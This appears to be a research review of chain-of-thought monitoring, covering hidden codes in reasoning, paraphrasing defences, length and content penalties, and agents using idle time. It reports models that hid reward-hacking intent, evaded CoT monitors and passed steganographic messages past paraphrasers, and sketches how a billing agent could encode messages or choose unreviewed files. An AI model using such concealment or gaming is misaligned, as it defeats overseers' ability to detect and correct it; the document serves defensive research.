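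A little training also helps models control their reasoning text. In an experiment for METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) fine-tuned four open models on just 240 examples of reasoning that followed instructions. Their average score on CoT-Control rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, even though the training used a different set of instructions. In one case, a model learned to put a nonsense word between all its other words, as instructed, but it no longer reasoned coherently. Models that try to reason in code face the same difficulty of controlling their text while still using it to think.

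Later models control the wording of their reasoning much better. OpenAI's scores rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. GPT-6 Astra then reached the 60.9% reported earlier, about as high as Sonnet 4.5's score for its ordinary output. The reassurance from OpenAI's March results no longer holds, at least for this model. Astra's score doesn't show that it can reason through a hidden code, because CoT-Control doesn't test whether a model can carry a second line of thought in its text. But poor control over wording is no longer a good reason to assume that Astra can't.

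Low scores on CoT-Control wouldn't rule out codes either. Skaf and colleagues' 3B model never had to follow an instruction about its wording. Training rewarded one particular substitution until the model made it every time. A model could learn a useful code in the same way without gaining general control over its reasoning, and it would then score poorly on CoT-Control while regularly using the code.

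## Does paraphrasing remove hidden reasoning?

A developer can disrupt a coded message without finding it. Suppose the billing agent writes debugging notes, a second model rewrites them in its own words, and the agent continues from the rewritten version. If the agent hid a message in choices between words like "begin" and "start", the rewrite probably scrambles it, but the facts about the double charge remain. The developer can also put this step between two agents, so that the one deploying the repair reads only a paraphrase of the other's note.

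As with deleted filler, the system also has to recompute the KV cache from the new text.

### Wardens who change the letters

Simmons's warden only reads the prisoners' letters. In network security, an *active warden* also alters what passes through. Internet data travels in packets, each with a header containing fields for delivery instructions. Some of these fields make no difference to an ordinary connection, so a program could hide data in them. An active warden can change anything that legitimate traffic doesn't need, so it resets these fields to standard values or fills them at random, whether or not they contain hidden data.

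Removing hidden messages is easier with network packets because a technical standard defines the purpose of each field. A chain of thought has no such standard, so the rewriting model has to judge what matters in each passage. A hidden message can survive in anything the rewriter keeps.

The idea of paraphrasing a model's written reasoning goes back at least to a comment under the 2022 post *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*. The commenter suggested training a model to rewrite the reasoning in a different format with the same meaning. Other suggestions were to delete parts of the reasoning at random and to make separately trained models respond to each other's thoughts.

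A summary removes details as well as wording, so it can destroy a message that depends on the order of the agent's remarks or its choice of example. A fixed form leaves even less room for a hidden message. If the billing agent fills in ten fields with four permitted answers each, the form can hide at most 20 bits. If the facts of the repair determine nine of the fields, an accurate form can hide only two bits. But the form also prevents the agent from reporting anything its designer didn't anticipate, such as a fault in a neighbouring program.

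*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* describes more elaborate structures. For example, a model could split a task into parts and give each part to a separate copy of itself, which sees only the text it needs. To pass on a hidden message, the model would have to put it in the part of the text that the right copy will read. Imposing such structure might substantially reduce performance, according to the roadmap.

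### How much of a message gets through?

In information theory, a rewriter is a noisy channel. Let *M* be the hidden message, *T* the original text and *R* the rewrite. If the rewriter sees only the text, then

*I*(*M*; *R*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *R*),

where *I* is mutual information. No decoder can recover more of the message than the rewrite shares with the original.

The agent's 500 tokens of notes had room for at most 250 hidden bits. Suppose the rewriter flips each bit with a probability of 0.25, independently of the others. The receiver's remaining uncertainty about each bit is

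*H*(0.25) = −0.25 log₂ 0.25 − 0.75 log₂ 0.75 ≈ 0.81 bits.

About 0.19 bits of each therefore survive, or 47 in all. That is just under six characters, compared with 31 before the rewrite.

To send a message reliably, the agent has to repeat it enough to correct the errors. If it sends each bit 25 times and the receiver takes the majority value, the notes can carry only ten bits, but all ten arrive correctly about 97% of the time.

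If each rewrite made independent random errors, a second would lower the ceiling from 47 bits to 11, and a third to less than three. Real rewrites may lower it by less, because a model that kept a feature of the text in one rewrite may well keep it in the next.

The number of changes matters less than how predictable they are. Suppose a model hides bits in its choice between "begin" and "start". If the rewriter always swapped the two words, every bit would be wrong, but the receiver could recover the whole message by flipping every bit. A good rewriter therefore always uses the same word or chooses at random, regardless of the original.

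The same arithmetic explains why watermarks can survive rewriting that would ruin a longer message. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as the work of a particular model. It usually conveys only whether the model wrote the text, so every word choice can contribute to that one signal. Suppose 250 two-way choices all fit the pattern and rewriting flips a quarter of them. About 188 still fit, compared with about 125 in unmarked text, a difference of nearly eight standard deviations. Real watermarks only make some words more likely, so they start with a weaker pattern and lose it sooner. But a signal with one fixed meaning, such as "act today", could survive for the same reason.

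Paraphrasing doesn't help against a code in the meaning of the text. A useful rewrite has to keep the original's meaning, so the mutual information *I*(*T*; *R*) can't be close to zero.

### Early tests

In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues reworded between a fifth and all of a model's chain of thought and found that the exact phrasing made little difference on maths and logic problems. Roger and Greenblatt cite this finding and conclude that models of the time probably weren't using codes to solve those problems.

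Roger and Greenblatt therefore had to build their own codes to test the defence. They hid random messages in answers to 256 general requests and 254 maths questions. They then had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword the answers, most of which came from the stronger GPT-4, and used a decoder to try to recover the messages. In one version, GPT-3.5 Turbo also received the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

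Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden content to less than two bits per answer. Only two kinds of code got more than one bit through, and these also lowered the quality of the answers most. Two other codes, taken from watermarking methods designed to carry several bits, got at most one bit through.

The study's headline figure is a ceiling of three bits per kilobyte. This fits the results, since two bits in one of the shorter answers, about 750 characters long, is 2.7 bits per thousand characters. But the figure isn't a proven limit, only an average for the codes tested, with a rewriter that knows the question and a penalty for suspicious text.

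An average can also hide occasional successes. If a 30-bit message gets through intact once in 15 attempts and otherwise arrives as nonsense, Roger and Greenblatt's formula gives a capacity of only about 1.6 bits, but an agent that needs to send just one message could keep trying. Small amounts can add up too. At three bits per kilobyte, an agent could collect 300 bits, or about 37 characters, by rereading 100 kilobytes of its own notes.

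Tests like this depend on how good the decoder is. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan et al., 2026) examined 7,200 texts in which models had tried to hide messages. In 168 cases, the decoding model failed to recover a message that a program could reconstruct. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4 mini 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 one. The paper didn't test rewriting, but a developer who tested a rewriter with a poor decoder could easily conclude that the rewriter had removed messages that were still there.

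Models can also recover some damaged messages. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of a hidden message, Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the original message in 44 of 58 cases, probably because it guessed the intended word. A rewriter that garbles only a few letters may therefore not stop a message made of ordinary words.

### Codes in the meaning

The most thorough comparison is in an appendix to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. In the paper's loan experiment, the right decision depends entirely on the applicant's nationality. Anwar and colleagues repeated it with six versions of the model, each of which conveyed nationality through the summary in a different way.

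They then had a model rewrite 1,000 summaries for each code, using either a mild prompt or a stronger one with instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. Before rewriting, every decision was correct. The table shows how many were still correct afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%.

| How the summary conveyed nationality | Mild rewriting | Strong rewriting |
|---|---|---|
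| Style of headings | 100% | 61% |
| Style of lists | 96% | 74% |
| Choice between two words | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Doubts about missing information | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable view of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

Mild rewriting fully removed only one of the six codes. Strong rewriting worked much better against codes based on format and wording, but hardly affected the two based on meaning. The score of 38% for strong rewriting is below chance, possibly because it often swapped the two words. A reader who knew this could reverse the decisions and be right 62% of the time.

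Strong rewriting also damaged the content. According to a judge model, it changed or lost relevant information in 16% of summaries, compared with 3% for mild rewriting. In one case, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of the same amount. On summaries without any code, strong rewriting lowered decision accuracy only from 69% to 66%, but it biased decisions toward acceptance. Accuracy rose from 71% to 74% for applications the model should accept and fell from 67% to 59% for those it should reject. Vague wording had removed some of the figures that counted against applicants.

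Each summary had to convey only one bit, so these results don't show that a model could carry a long plan through a rewriter. A code in the meaning of a text is also often easier for a monitor to notice. For example, an untrained model could interpret the tone of the loan summaries.

But a code in the meaning doesn't have to be obvious. The billing agent might illustrate the bug with a customer in Leeds if one engineer is on duty and a customer in York if another is. A faithful paraphrase would keep the city, and the example wouldn't look odd. Sheffield and colleagues similarly say that training could produce a model whose text carries its reasoning in the content, but not in a way that a reader would naturally interpret.

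A rewriter could in principle replace the example, change the order of the remarks or choose another approach, but Roger and Greenblatt explain that a trusted rewriter is usually weaker than the model it rewrites, so it may not be able to think of an equally good example. With program code, it may not understand the rest of the program well enough to know whether it can safely swap two steps. They suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an unusual example where a standard one would do.

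### Rewriting as a test

Paraphrasing can also help show whether a model uses a code. If paraphrasing the reasoning makes the answers worse, the model may have relied on something other than the reasoning's meaning.

Testing for hidden reasoning by rewording each passage as the model writes it can mislead, because unfamiliar text can distract a model that isn't hiding reasoning in code. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, reports that asking a Claude model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks lowered its accuracy on maths problems by 7%, without any rewording.

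Roger avoided this problem by training on the reworded text. He had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to correct answers in maths. He then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two did almost equally well on 1,500 attempts at maths problems, so the exact wording probably contributed little.

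The base model performed poorly when trained to answer after empty reasoning or after counting to 3,000, so the reasoning was contributing something that extra tokens alone couldn't. Roger learned less from deleting random words. Removing 20% of the words hurt performance badly, but equally for original and paraphrased reasoning, so the likely cause was just damaged text.

Anthropic used the same method to look for codes in Claude Opus 4.6. Anwar and colleagues argue that a finding of no difference is hard to interpret, because the paraphrase may have preserved the code. Their loan experiment supports this, since its mild prompt was adapted from the one Roger used. The base model might also fail to learn a code from the examples. A developer can check this by comparing the copy trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If they perform equally well, the copy has probably learned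 whatever made the reasoning useful.

A gap between the two copies would be ambiguous too, because the paraphrase might have dropped a real step or used a style that is harder to learn. If rewording breaks only part of a code, the gap understates the code's contribution. For example, if rewording removes a fifth of that contribution, a gap of two percentage points could mean that the code contributes ten points.

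Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, propose a cheaper test that needs no retraining. If *p* is the probability that a model gives to its answer after its own reasoning, and *p*′ is the probability after a paraphrase, their score is

(log *p*′ − log *p*) / −(log *p*′ + log *p*).

A score near zero means the wording made no difference, and a score near −1 means the paraphrase made the answer much less likely. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples per task, with numbers and important words replaced using a fixed codebook. As they hoped, the model's scores were consistently negative.

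The score can exaggerate small changes when a model is nearly certain. A fall from 99% to 95% gives −0.67, not much better than the −0.84 for a fall from 90% to 30%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing versions of one model during training, as Liu and colleagues do, than for judging a single result. Their fixed codebook was also an easy case, since a code in the text's meaning could survive the paraphrase and score close to zero.

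### Rewriting as a standing barrier

A developer who paraphrases everything a model writes doesn't need to know whether the model uses a code, but the drawbacks apply to every task. In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to general requests by 8%, though it made little difference in maths. Using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4's text added only 5% to the price at the time, but about 50% to the delay. For an agent that writes hundreds of passages before finishing a job, the delay would matter more than the price.

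The rewriter also must not preserve codes on purpose, which is a reason to use a weaker model or one from a different developer. But it must be capable enough to avoid introducing errors. If it changes a note about a yearly charge into one about a monthly charge, the billing agent might create a new bug while fixing the old one. A monitor should read the original notes as well as the rewrite, because rewording can soften or remove a remark that would have exposed the agent.

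Developers can reduce the loss of performance by training a model to work with reworded reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues report that rewording moderately reduces performance without this training. They also report that Anthropic's system card for Mythos suggests current models can be trained to cope with some kinds of rewording. Training with a rewriter also encourages a model to write clearly, because the model does worse when the rewriter misinterprets its reasoning.

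The same training also gives a model the chance to learn codes that survive paraphrasing. The roadmap describes *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew et al., 2024), in which two models learned to pass hidden messages despite a paraphraser meant to stop them. The researchers tried many paraphrasers, and the models could still succeed with enough training pressure. The researchers were deliberately trying to produce collusion, so the results don't show that ordinary training would do the same. They do show that a paraphraser effective against today's codes may not work against a model that has trained with it.

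The roadmap therefore suggests training without a rewriter and adding one only when the model is in use. If performance stays the same, the model probably isn't relying on codes that the rewriter can remove. If training without a rewriter does lead to codes, a developer could train with one rewriter and then use a very different one, hoping that a code adapted to the first won't survive the second. Both options are likely to reduce accuracy more than using the same rewriter throughout, because the model hasn't practised with the rewording it faces in use.

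Another approach is to translate the code instead of destroying it. Anwar and colleagues trained a small rewriter on the reasoning of a model that used code words for the two sides of a coin. They rewarded the rewriter for making the text useful to a model that didn't know the code, and penalised it for changing the first model's answers. It nearly eliminated the difference between the two models by putting the hidden information into a form that both could use. A rewriter trained only to preserve the answers didn't do this. The method looks promising for monitoring, but the coin task is very simple and, like measuring the steganographic gap, the method needs a well-chosen test question.

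Even a perfect rewriter acts only after the agent finishes a passage. Until then, the agent can read any information it has encoded in that passage, so if the text is rewritten every 500 tokens, a 60-layer model could still take up to 30,000 hidden steps between rewrites. Rewriting every 50 tokens would reduce that to 3,000, but the rewriter would have to reword fragments without seeing how they continue, and the constant interruptions could distract the agent.

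Rewriting also doesn't prevent reasoning inside the forward passes, and a model can use a rewritten passage as filler just as well as the original. The strong rewriter in the loan experiment tended to produce longer text, which would give a model more tokens to compute on. A faithful paraphrase will keep the agent's choice of file for the new tests, even if the agent never wrote down its real reason for choosing it.

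## What happens when a model is made to write less of its reasoning?

The company could shorten the billing agent's notes instead of rewording them. A token limit directly limits spare capacity only if the agent didn't need the text that was cut. If the agent did need it, the work may move into the forward passes.

The company could limit the agent's written reasoning in several ways, with quite different effects. It could cut the agent off partway through its reasoning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. It could reward short reasoning during training, which may teach the model to work differently. Or it could penalise particular content, such as any mention of cheating.

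### Stopping a model that has already decided

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a CoT comes after the model has settled on its answer. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, cut off each CoT at many points, and tried three ways of predicting the final answer from what came before. They trained a small classifier (a probe) to read the answer from the model's internal states, made the model answer immediately, and had a monitor predict the answer from only the text so far.

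On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the answer long before the monitor could. On a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in the model's answer before the model had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed.

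On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both started near chance and improved at similar rates. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its text lagged behind its internal state even on hard questions.

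Text that a model writes after settling on an answer is spare capacity, because the assigned task no longer depends on it. The model could use the computation behind that text, and its choice of words, to pursue a second goal without doing worse at the assigned task.

Boppana and colleagues removed much of this text by stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached a set threshold. On the easy questions, a threshold of 95% cut 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On the hard questions, a threshold of 80% cut 50% of the tokens and again kept 97% of the original accuracy. For a CoT of 1,000 tokens, the first cut removes 680 tokens, which could hold 340 hidden bits at half a bit of free choice per token.

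However, text written after an apparent decision can still change the answer. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in the wrong answer, but at step 38 the model identified a difference between two versions of the language and corrected its answer. Stopping the model at 90% confidence would have left the answer wrong.

It is also unclear how to apply this method to agents, because a software repair has no fixed list of answers, like options A to D, for a probe to choose from. Stopping the agent's reasoning early doesn't undo decisions it has already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's internal states whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those states to push the model towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples,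 depending on the model and test. The model then often wrote a justification for the new decision. If the billing agent has already decided to look up its reviewer, cutting its reasoning short may remove the explanation without changing the decision.

### Rewarding brevity

Training a model for brevity rewards it for moving its reasoning elsewhere, whereas stopping it early during use does not. The clearest demonstration is *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), in which Deng, Choi and Shieber aimed to make models do their written steps internally. They started with a model that wrote out its reasoning, then removed the steps from its training examples a few at a time until it gave the answer with no written steps. The smallest version of GPT-2 learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training without written steps failed beyond four digits.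 The model needed the written steps at first, but training moved that work into its forward passes without adding layers.

Length penalties are less deliberate, but they reward any way of reaching the right answer in fewer tokens. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three versions on models with 4 to 8 billion parameters:

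- ThinkPrune cuts off every training answer at a fixed length and rewards it if it is correct. Answers that are already short enough are under no pressure to get shorter.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for missing it in either direction.
- Group length penalty rewards correct answers for being shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the pressure continues however short they get.

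The researchers trained the models on 2,223 competition maths problems, then tested them on other tasks. In one test, they added something that might sway the model, such as signs of the user's political views, and a monitor had to tell from the model's chain of thought whether the addition had changed the answer. The monitor was scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching real influence without raising false alarms.

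Political views and similar preferences remained easy to detect. No model's score fell by more than 0.08, even though some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Many still began by summarising the user's views and relating the answer to them, which takes only a sentence.

Misleading hints in medical questions were harder to detect under heavy compression. A hint might say that most of the model's colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Detection scores fell by 0.1 or less for most of the trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three trained with a target of 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Sometimes the model stopped mentioning the hint. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored it in 40% of the answers that matched the hint, up from 6% before training. In other cases, the model mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with its own medical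 argument.

The drop depended on how much the reasoning had been shortened rather than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote more than Qwen3-8B after ThinkPrune, but it scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. A developer therefore can't choose a single number of tokens that is safe for every model.

This may also explain why earlier results disagreed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, a 2025 study found that penalizing word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, while a 2026 study found that a length penalty reduced it in simple artificial tasks. In the 2025 study, some models learned to reason about cheating in Chinese, which may have been a way around the penalty. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a counter that splits text at spaces would find very few.

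Shorter reasoning also made it harder to predict what a model would do on similar questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues asked other models to make these predictions with and without the CoT, and the CoT became significantly less useful in 11 of 15 combinations of model and training method. This was mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, not because the CoT left out information. Even a perfect explanation would have been less useful for predicting their answers. Before training, Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes in every patient with a diabetic glucose level and ruled it out in 99% of the others. After training with a medium length target, it predicted diabetes in about a quarter of patients with normal glucose, though its reasoning still treated glucose as a major factor.

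*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training GPT-OSS 120B with a length penalty cut its average CoT on GPQA-Diamond from 71 sentences to 24. Passages that clearly changed the probability of the model's final answer made up 29.0% of the text before this training and 26.4% after it. Their share would have risen if the training had removed only padding. The small drop could be due to chance, but the result suggests that the penalty cut useful and useless text at about the same rate.

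### A smaller model that writes more

The opposite approach is to let the model write more. OpenAI's December 2025 study measured monitorability with 13 evaluations and found that it generally improved when models reasoned for longer. In almost every setting, reading the CoT was also far more effective than reading only the actions and final answers. But a monitor doesn't need a record of everything the model computes, so more text isn't always more useful. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model doing long multiplication can leave out 2 × 2 = 4 without confusing a monitor that can fill in that step.

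OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pre-training computation varied by a factor of about 100. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it has more opportunity to reason without writing. OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that had similar ability, reasoned for longer and was easier to monitor. Boppana and colleagues found a similar pattern in smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, whose internal states revealed the final answer later than the full model's did.

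OpenAI calls the drawback of this swap a "monitorability tax", because the smaller model needs more computation than the large model did with brief reasoning. If the developer instead used that extra computation for longer reasoning in the large model, the result would be slightly more capable but harder to monitor. OpenAI didn't count the extra waiting time, which could matter for an agent that reasons before hundreds of actions. It also trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't fit the trend well, so the exact size of the tax is uncertain.

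The swap would give the billing agent more text to hide a code in, but it could still be worthwhile, because the company can paraphrase text and can't easily read internal states.

Training a model to write more may not have the same benefit as letting it write more after training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that allowing longer text during reinforcement learning may reduce the gains in monitorability, even when the model performs better. It also found lower monitorability on harder tasks, while Boppana and colleagues found that models relied more on their written reasoning on such tasks. These results are compatible because a model may need its written reasoning even when a monitor struggles to follow it.

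Asking the model follow-up questions takes less compute. OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the context and asked, for example, whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. This improved monitorability, especially when the model had reasoned only briefly at first. The reasoning the model wrote before answering the follow-up helped the monitor more than the answer itself. This is encouraging for honest models that leave things out to save tokens, but a scheming model would have a reason to leave them out again.

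### Penalising what the model writes

A developer who reads a plan to cheat in a model's CoT may want to train the plan away. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In programming tasks, a monitor that read the CoT was much better at catching reward hacking than one that saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised suspicious reasoning during training, the model learned to hide its intent and kept cheating. They described CoT monitorability as "very fragile" in a summary quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. OpenAI now aims to avoid strong direct pressure on the CoT, according to Guan and colleagues.

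In an extreme case from *Monitorability Is Trainable*, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible programming tests while evading a CoT monitor. The version they selected cheated in 86.3% of its answers, and the monitor caught only 1.4% of those answers. The model's CoT averaged 53 tokens, so the monitor had little to read.

Penalising only the final output doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the pressure can spread to the reasoning. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may also start to write harmless-looking reasoning. And because the answer depends on the reasoning, harmless-looking reasoning may make a harmless-looking answer more likely, so training rewards both. Drori and colleagues introduced a remedy for each effect, and together the remedies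 gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

An earlier version of this work appeared as lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues' *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (2025). In response, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, cautioned that the experiment covered a single task and that the cheat probably needed little or no reasoning. A model can easily stop mentioning something it never needed to write. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable*, another study has since found that concealment learned from output penalties can spread to unseen tasks. That weakens the objection about a single task, but not the one about cheats that need little or no reasoning.

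Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that wasn't part of any production model (results quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The training process had access to the model's thoughts, so it put direct pressure on them. Over the run, features of the answers associated with reward hacking rose by 26%, while words associated with it became 61% less frequent in the model's text. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the training process didn't have access to the thoughts, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

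Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 would have been visible in the reasoning and 11 silent. By the end there would have been 126, with 80 visible and 46 silent. A developer who counted only the visible hacks would have thought cheating had fallen by a tenth. But this was one small run, and nearly two-thirds of the hacks were still visible at the end.

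None of these models had to write less overall. The pressure applied only to particular content, and Skaf and colleagues found that a model can also respond to it by substituting other words. But omitting the words is simpler when the model doesn't need them, and it leaves no code for a paraphraser to disrupt or a monitor to decipher.

### Rewarding reasoning that is informative

*Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that at least some of this damage is reversible. The researchers reward a CoT for revealing what the model is about to produce. If *X* is the prompt, *Z* the CoT and *O* the output, the aim is to increase

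*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*),

the amount that the CoT reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

To estimate this, they sample several chains of thought and outputs for the same prompt. They then check how probable the model considers each output after its own CoT, compared with its average probability after all of them. For output *i* of *n*, the reward is

*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) × [log *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log (1/*n* Σₖ *p*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

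where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens.

Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own CoT, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The four probabilities average 0.3, so the reward is log₂(0.8/0.3), or about 1.4 bits. If the CoT contained only generalities, such as a promise to think carefully, the answer would be equally likely after all four CoTs and the reward would be zero.

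Two further rules prevent the model from increasing its reward in easy ways. The first stops the reward from increasing once a CoT is more informative than about three-quarters of the CoTs for the same prompt, so the model has to improve its least informative reasoning. The second penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given CoT, because it could otherwise increase the reward by giving old phrases new private meanings.

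They first tested this on the shortened reasoning of GPT-OSS 120B. Another model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 based on how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easily a person could follow it. The last two columns show the effect of the repair.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Loss recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
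| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The model recovered over half of the loss on GPQA-Diamond, while its CoT stayed much shorter than the original. Two other judges gave similar results on that test. But the original loss was small. Simply rewarding the model for writing more was also competitive in this experiment, so the recovery may have come mainly from the added length.

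Extra length alone couldn't explain the results for the model that hid its cheating. The new training reduced cheating from 86.3% to 26.6% of answers, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cases, up from 1.4%, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Training that only rewarded a similar amount of text left cheating at 64.4%, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of it. Most of the improvement came from the model writing different reasoning that led to correct programs, rather than confessing to the same cheats.

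This is good evidence that a developer can repair concealment caused by training, at least in models that aren't trying to resist. The method doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, because the model itself scores how informative its CoT is. A model that started with a private code could decode it, and so could earn the reward by using it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper on the same approach, shows that information about the output is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring. The method could also miss a plan meant for later use, as could the test for a steganographic gap. The researchers haven't yet established how well the repair survives further training or deliberate evasion.

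### Surplus text and needed text

A token limit reduces spare capacity safely when it removes text that neither the model nor the monitor needs, such as DeepSeek-R1's third pass through the meanings of "New World Order". Cutting that pass reduces accuracy only slightly and leaves the model less room to reason about a second goal.

Limits are more dangerous when the model needs the text to do its task. If a developer imposes a tight limit only when the model is used, and not in training, the model may fail, but that is easy to notice. If the developer trains the model under that limit, the model may learn to do the same work without writing it down, as GPT-2 did with multiplication. The developer can check for this by testing the model without a CoT before and after the training. If it does much better after training, that would suggest that some of the reasoning had moved inside the network.

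Some text is useful only to the monitor. A model doesn't have to write that a colleague's opinion swayed its diagnosis, and the billing agent doesn't have to write that it chose a file because nobody reviews it. Rewarding brevity encourages models to drop such remarks, which use tokens without raising the score. Penalties on content remove them more directly. In both cases, the factor the model no longer mentions can still influence its decision.

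Early stopping is therefore the safest way to shorten reasoning, as long as the developer adjusts it to the task's difficulty and doesn't also train the model under it. A mild length penalty can be acceptable if tests show that monitors still catch what they caught before. No fixed limit will stay safe for long, though, because better pre-training lets models do more without a CoT, as OpenAI found.

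## Can an agent use waiting time and spare tool calls for hidden work?

The billing agent usually does no reasoning while it waits for a test run to finish. A language model computes only during a forward pass, and an ordinary system doesn't run one until the tool returns its result. A forty-minute test therefore gives the model no more opportunity to reason than a one-second test.

Waiting time becomes spare capacity only if the model, or something it started, keeps working during the wait. The system may let the model write more tokens before the result arrives. The agent may also have started a background program or given work to other agents. If it finishes the repair with 88 tool calls and 50 minutes left, it may keep working unless something ends the job.

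Some experimental models can compute without producing tokens. When its context window fills up, the model in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) enters a "sleep" phase. It makes several extra passes over the text before clearing its KV cache, and these passes update an internal memory that later predictions use. If a developer ran such passes during every wait, the model would spend idle time on unreadable computation, with the same problems as other opaque memories.

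### What waiting time is worth

Developers have good reasons to use idle time. *IdleSpec* (2026), by researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, measured how much of it agents have. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions in which agents often train models, tools ran for more than 12.5 times as long as the agent spent reasoning. Waits varied widely. On GAIA, a set of general research tasks, about a quarter of tool calls finished faster than a single reasoning step.

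In one study, agents drafted possible next steps while a tool ran, some in case it succeeded and others in case it failed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised average accuracy on GAIA and a search benchmark from 50.5% to 55.6%. On MLE-Bench, the agent won medals in ten of 22 competitions instead of eight. The benefit depended on the amount of idle time. Accuracy stayed at 50% on the GAIA tasks with the least idle time and rose from 39% to 46% on those with the most. Planning during the wait helped, but summarising past work or criticising the current step didn't help consistently. A scheming model would also want to use the time for planning.

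Other systems use asynchronous tool calls, which let the model continue independent work while a tool runs. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models study background material before anyone asked a question about it, and write down inferences that might be useful later. On two sets of maths problems, the models then needed about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. The method worked best when the question was easy to predict from the material.

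The same is probably true of an agent preparing for a review. If the engineer asks the same questions about every repair, the agent can work out its answers while the tests run. Less predictable questions would make that preparation less useful.

In both methods the model writes its ideas as ordinary text, so a monitor can read them if the system keeps them. In one *IdleSpec* test, a small Qwen model wrote 5,284 tokens per task while waiting and 5,966 at other times. A log without the text written while waiting would omit almost half of what the agent wrote.

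### Side tasks in the action log

In January 2026, METR published an early test of whether agents can use spare actions without a monitor noticing. METR gave each agent one of six main tasks, such as looking up an election result or finishing a machine-learning exercise, and a side task to complete discreetly. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing software with a known security flaw. Each monitor knew only the main task, and it read the log to estimate how likely the agent was to have been doing something else. METR set each monitor's alarm threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs.

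On average, monitors caught 52% of GPT-5's successful side tasks when they couldn't see its reasoning and 80% when they could. The increase was smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 72% to 78%, perhaps because the monitors saw only summaries of its reasoning. More capable agents escaped detection more often, and more capable monitors caught more side tasks.

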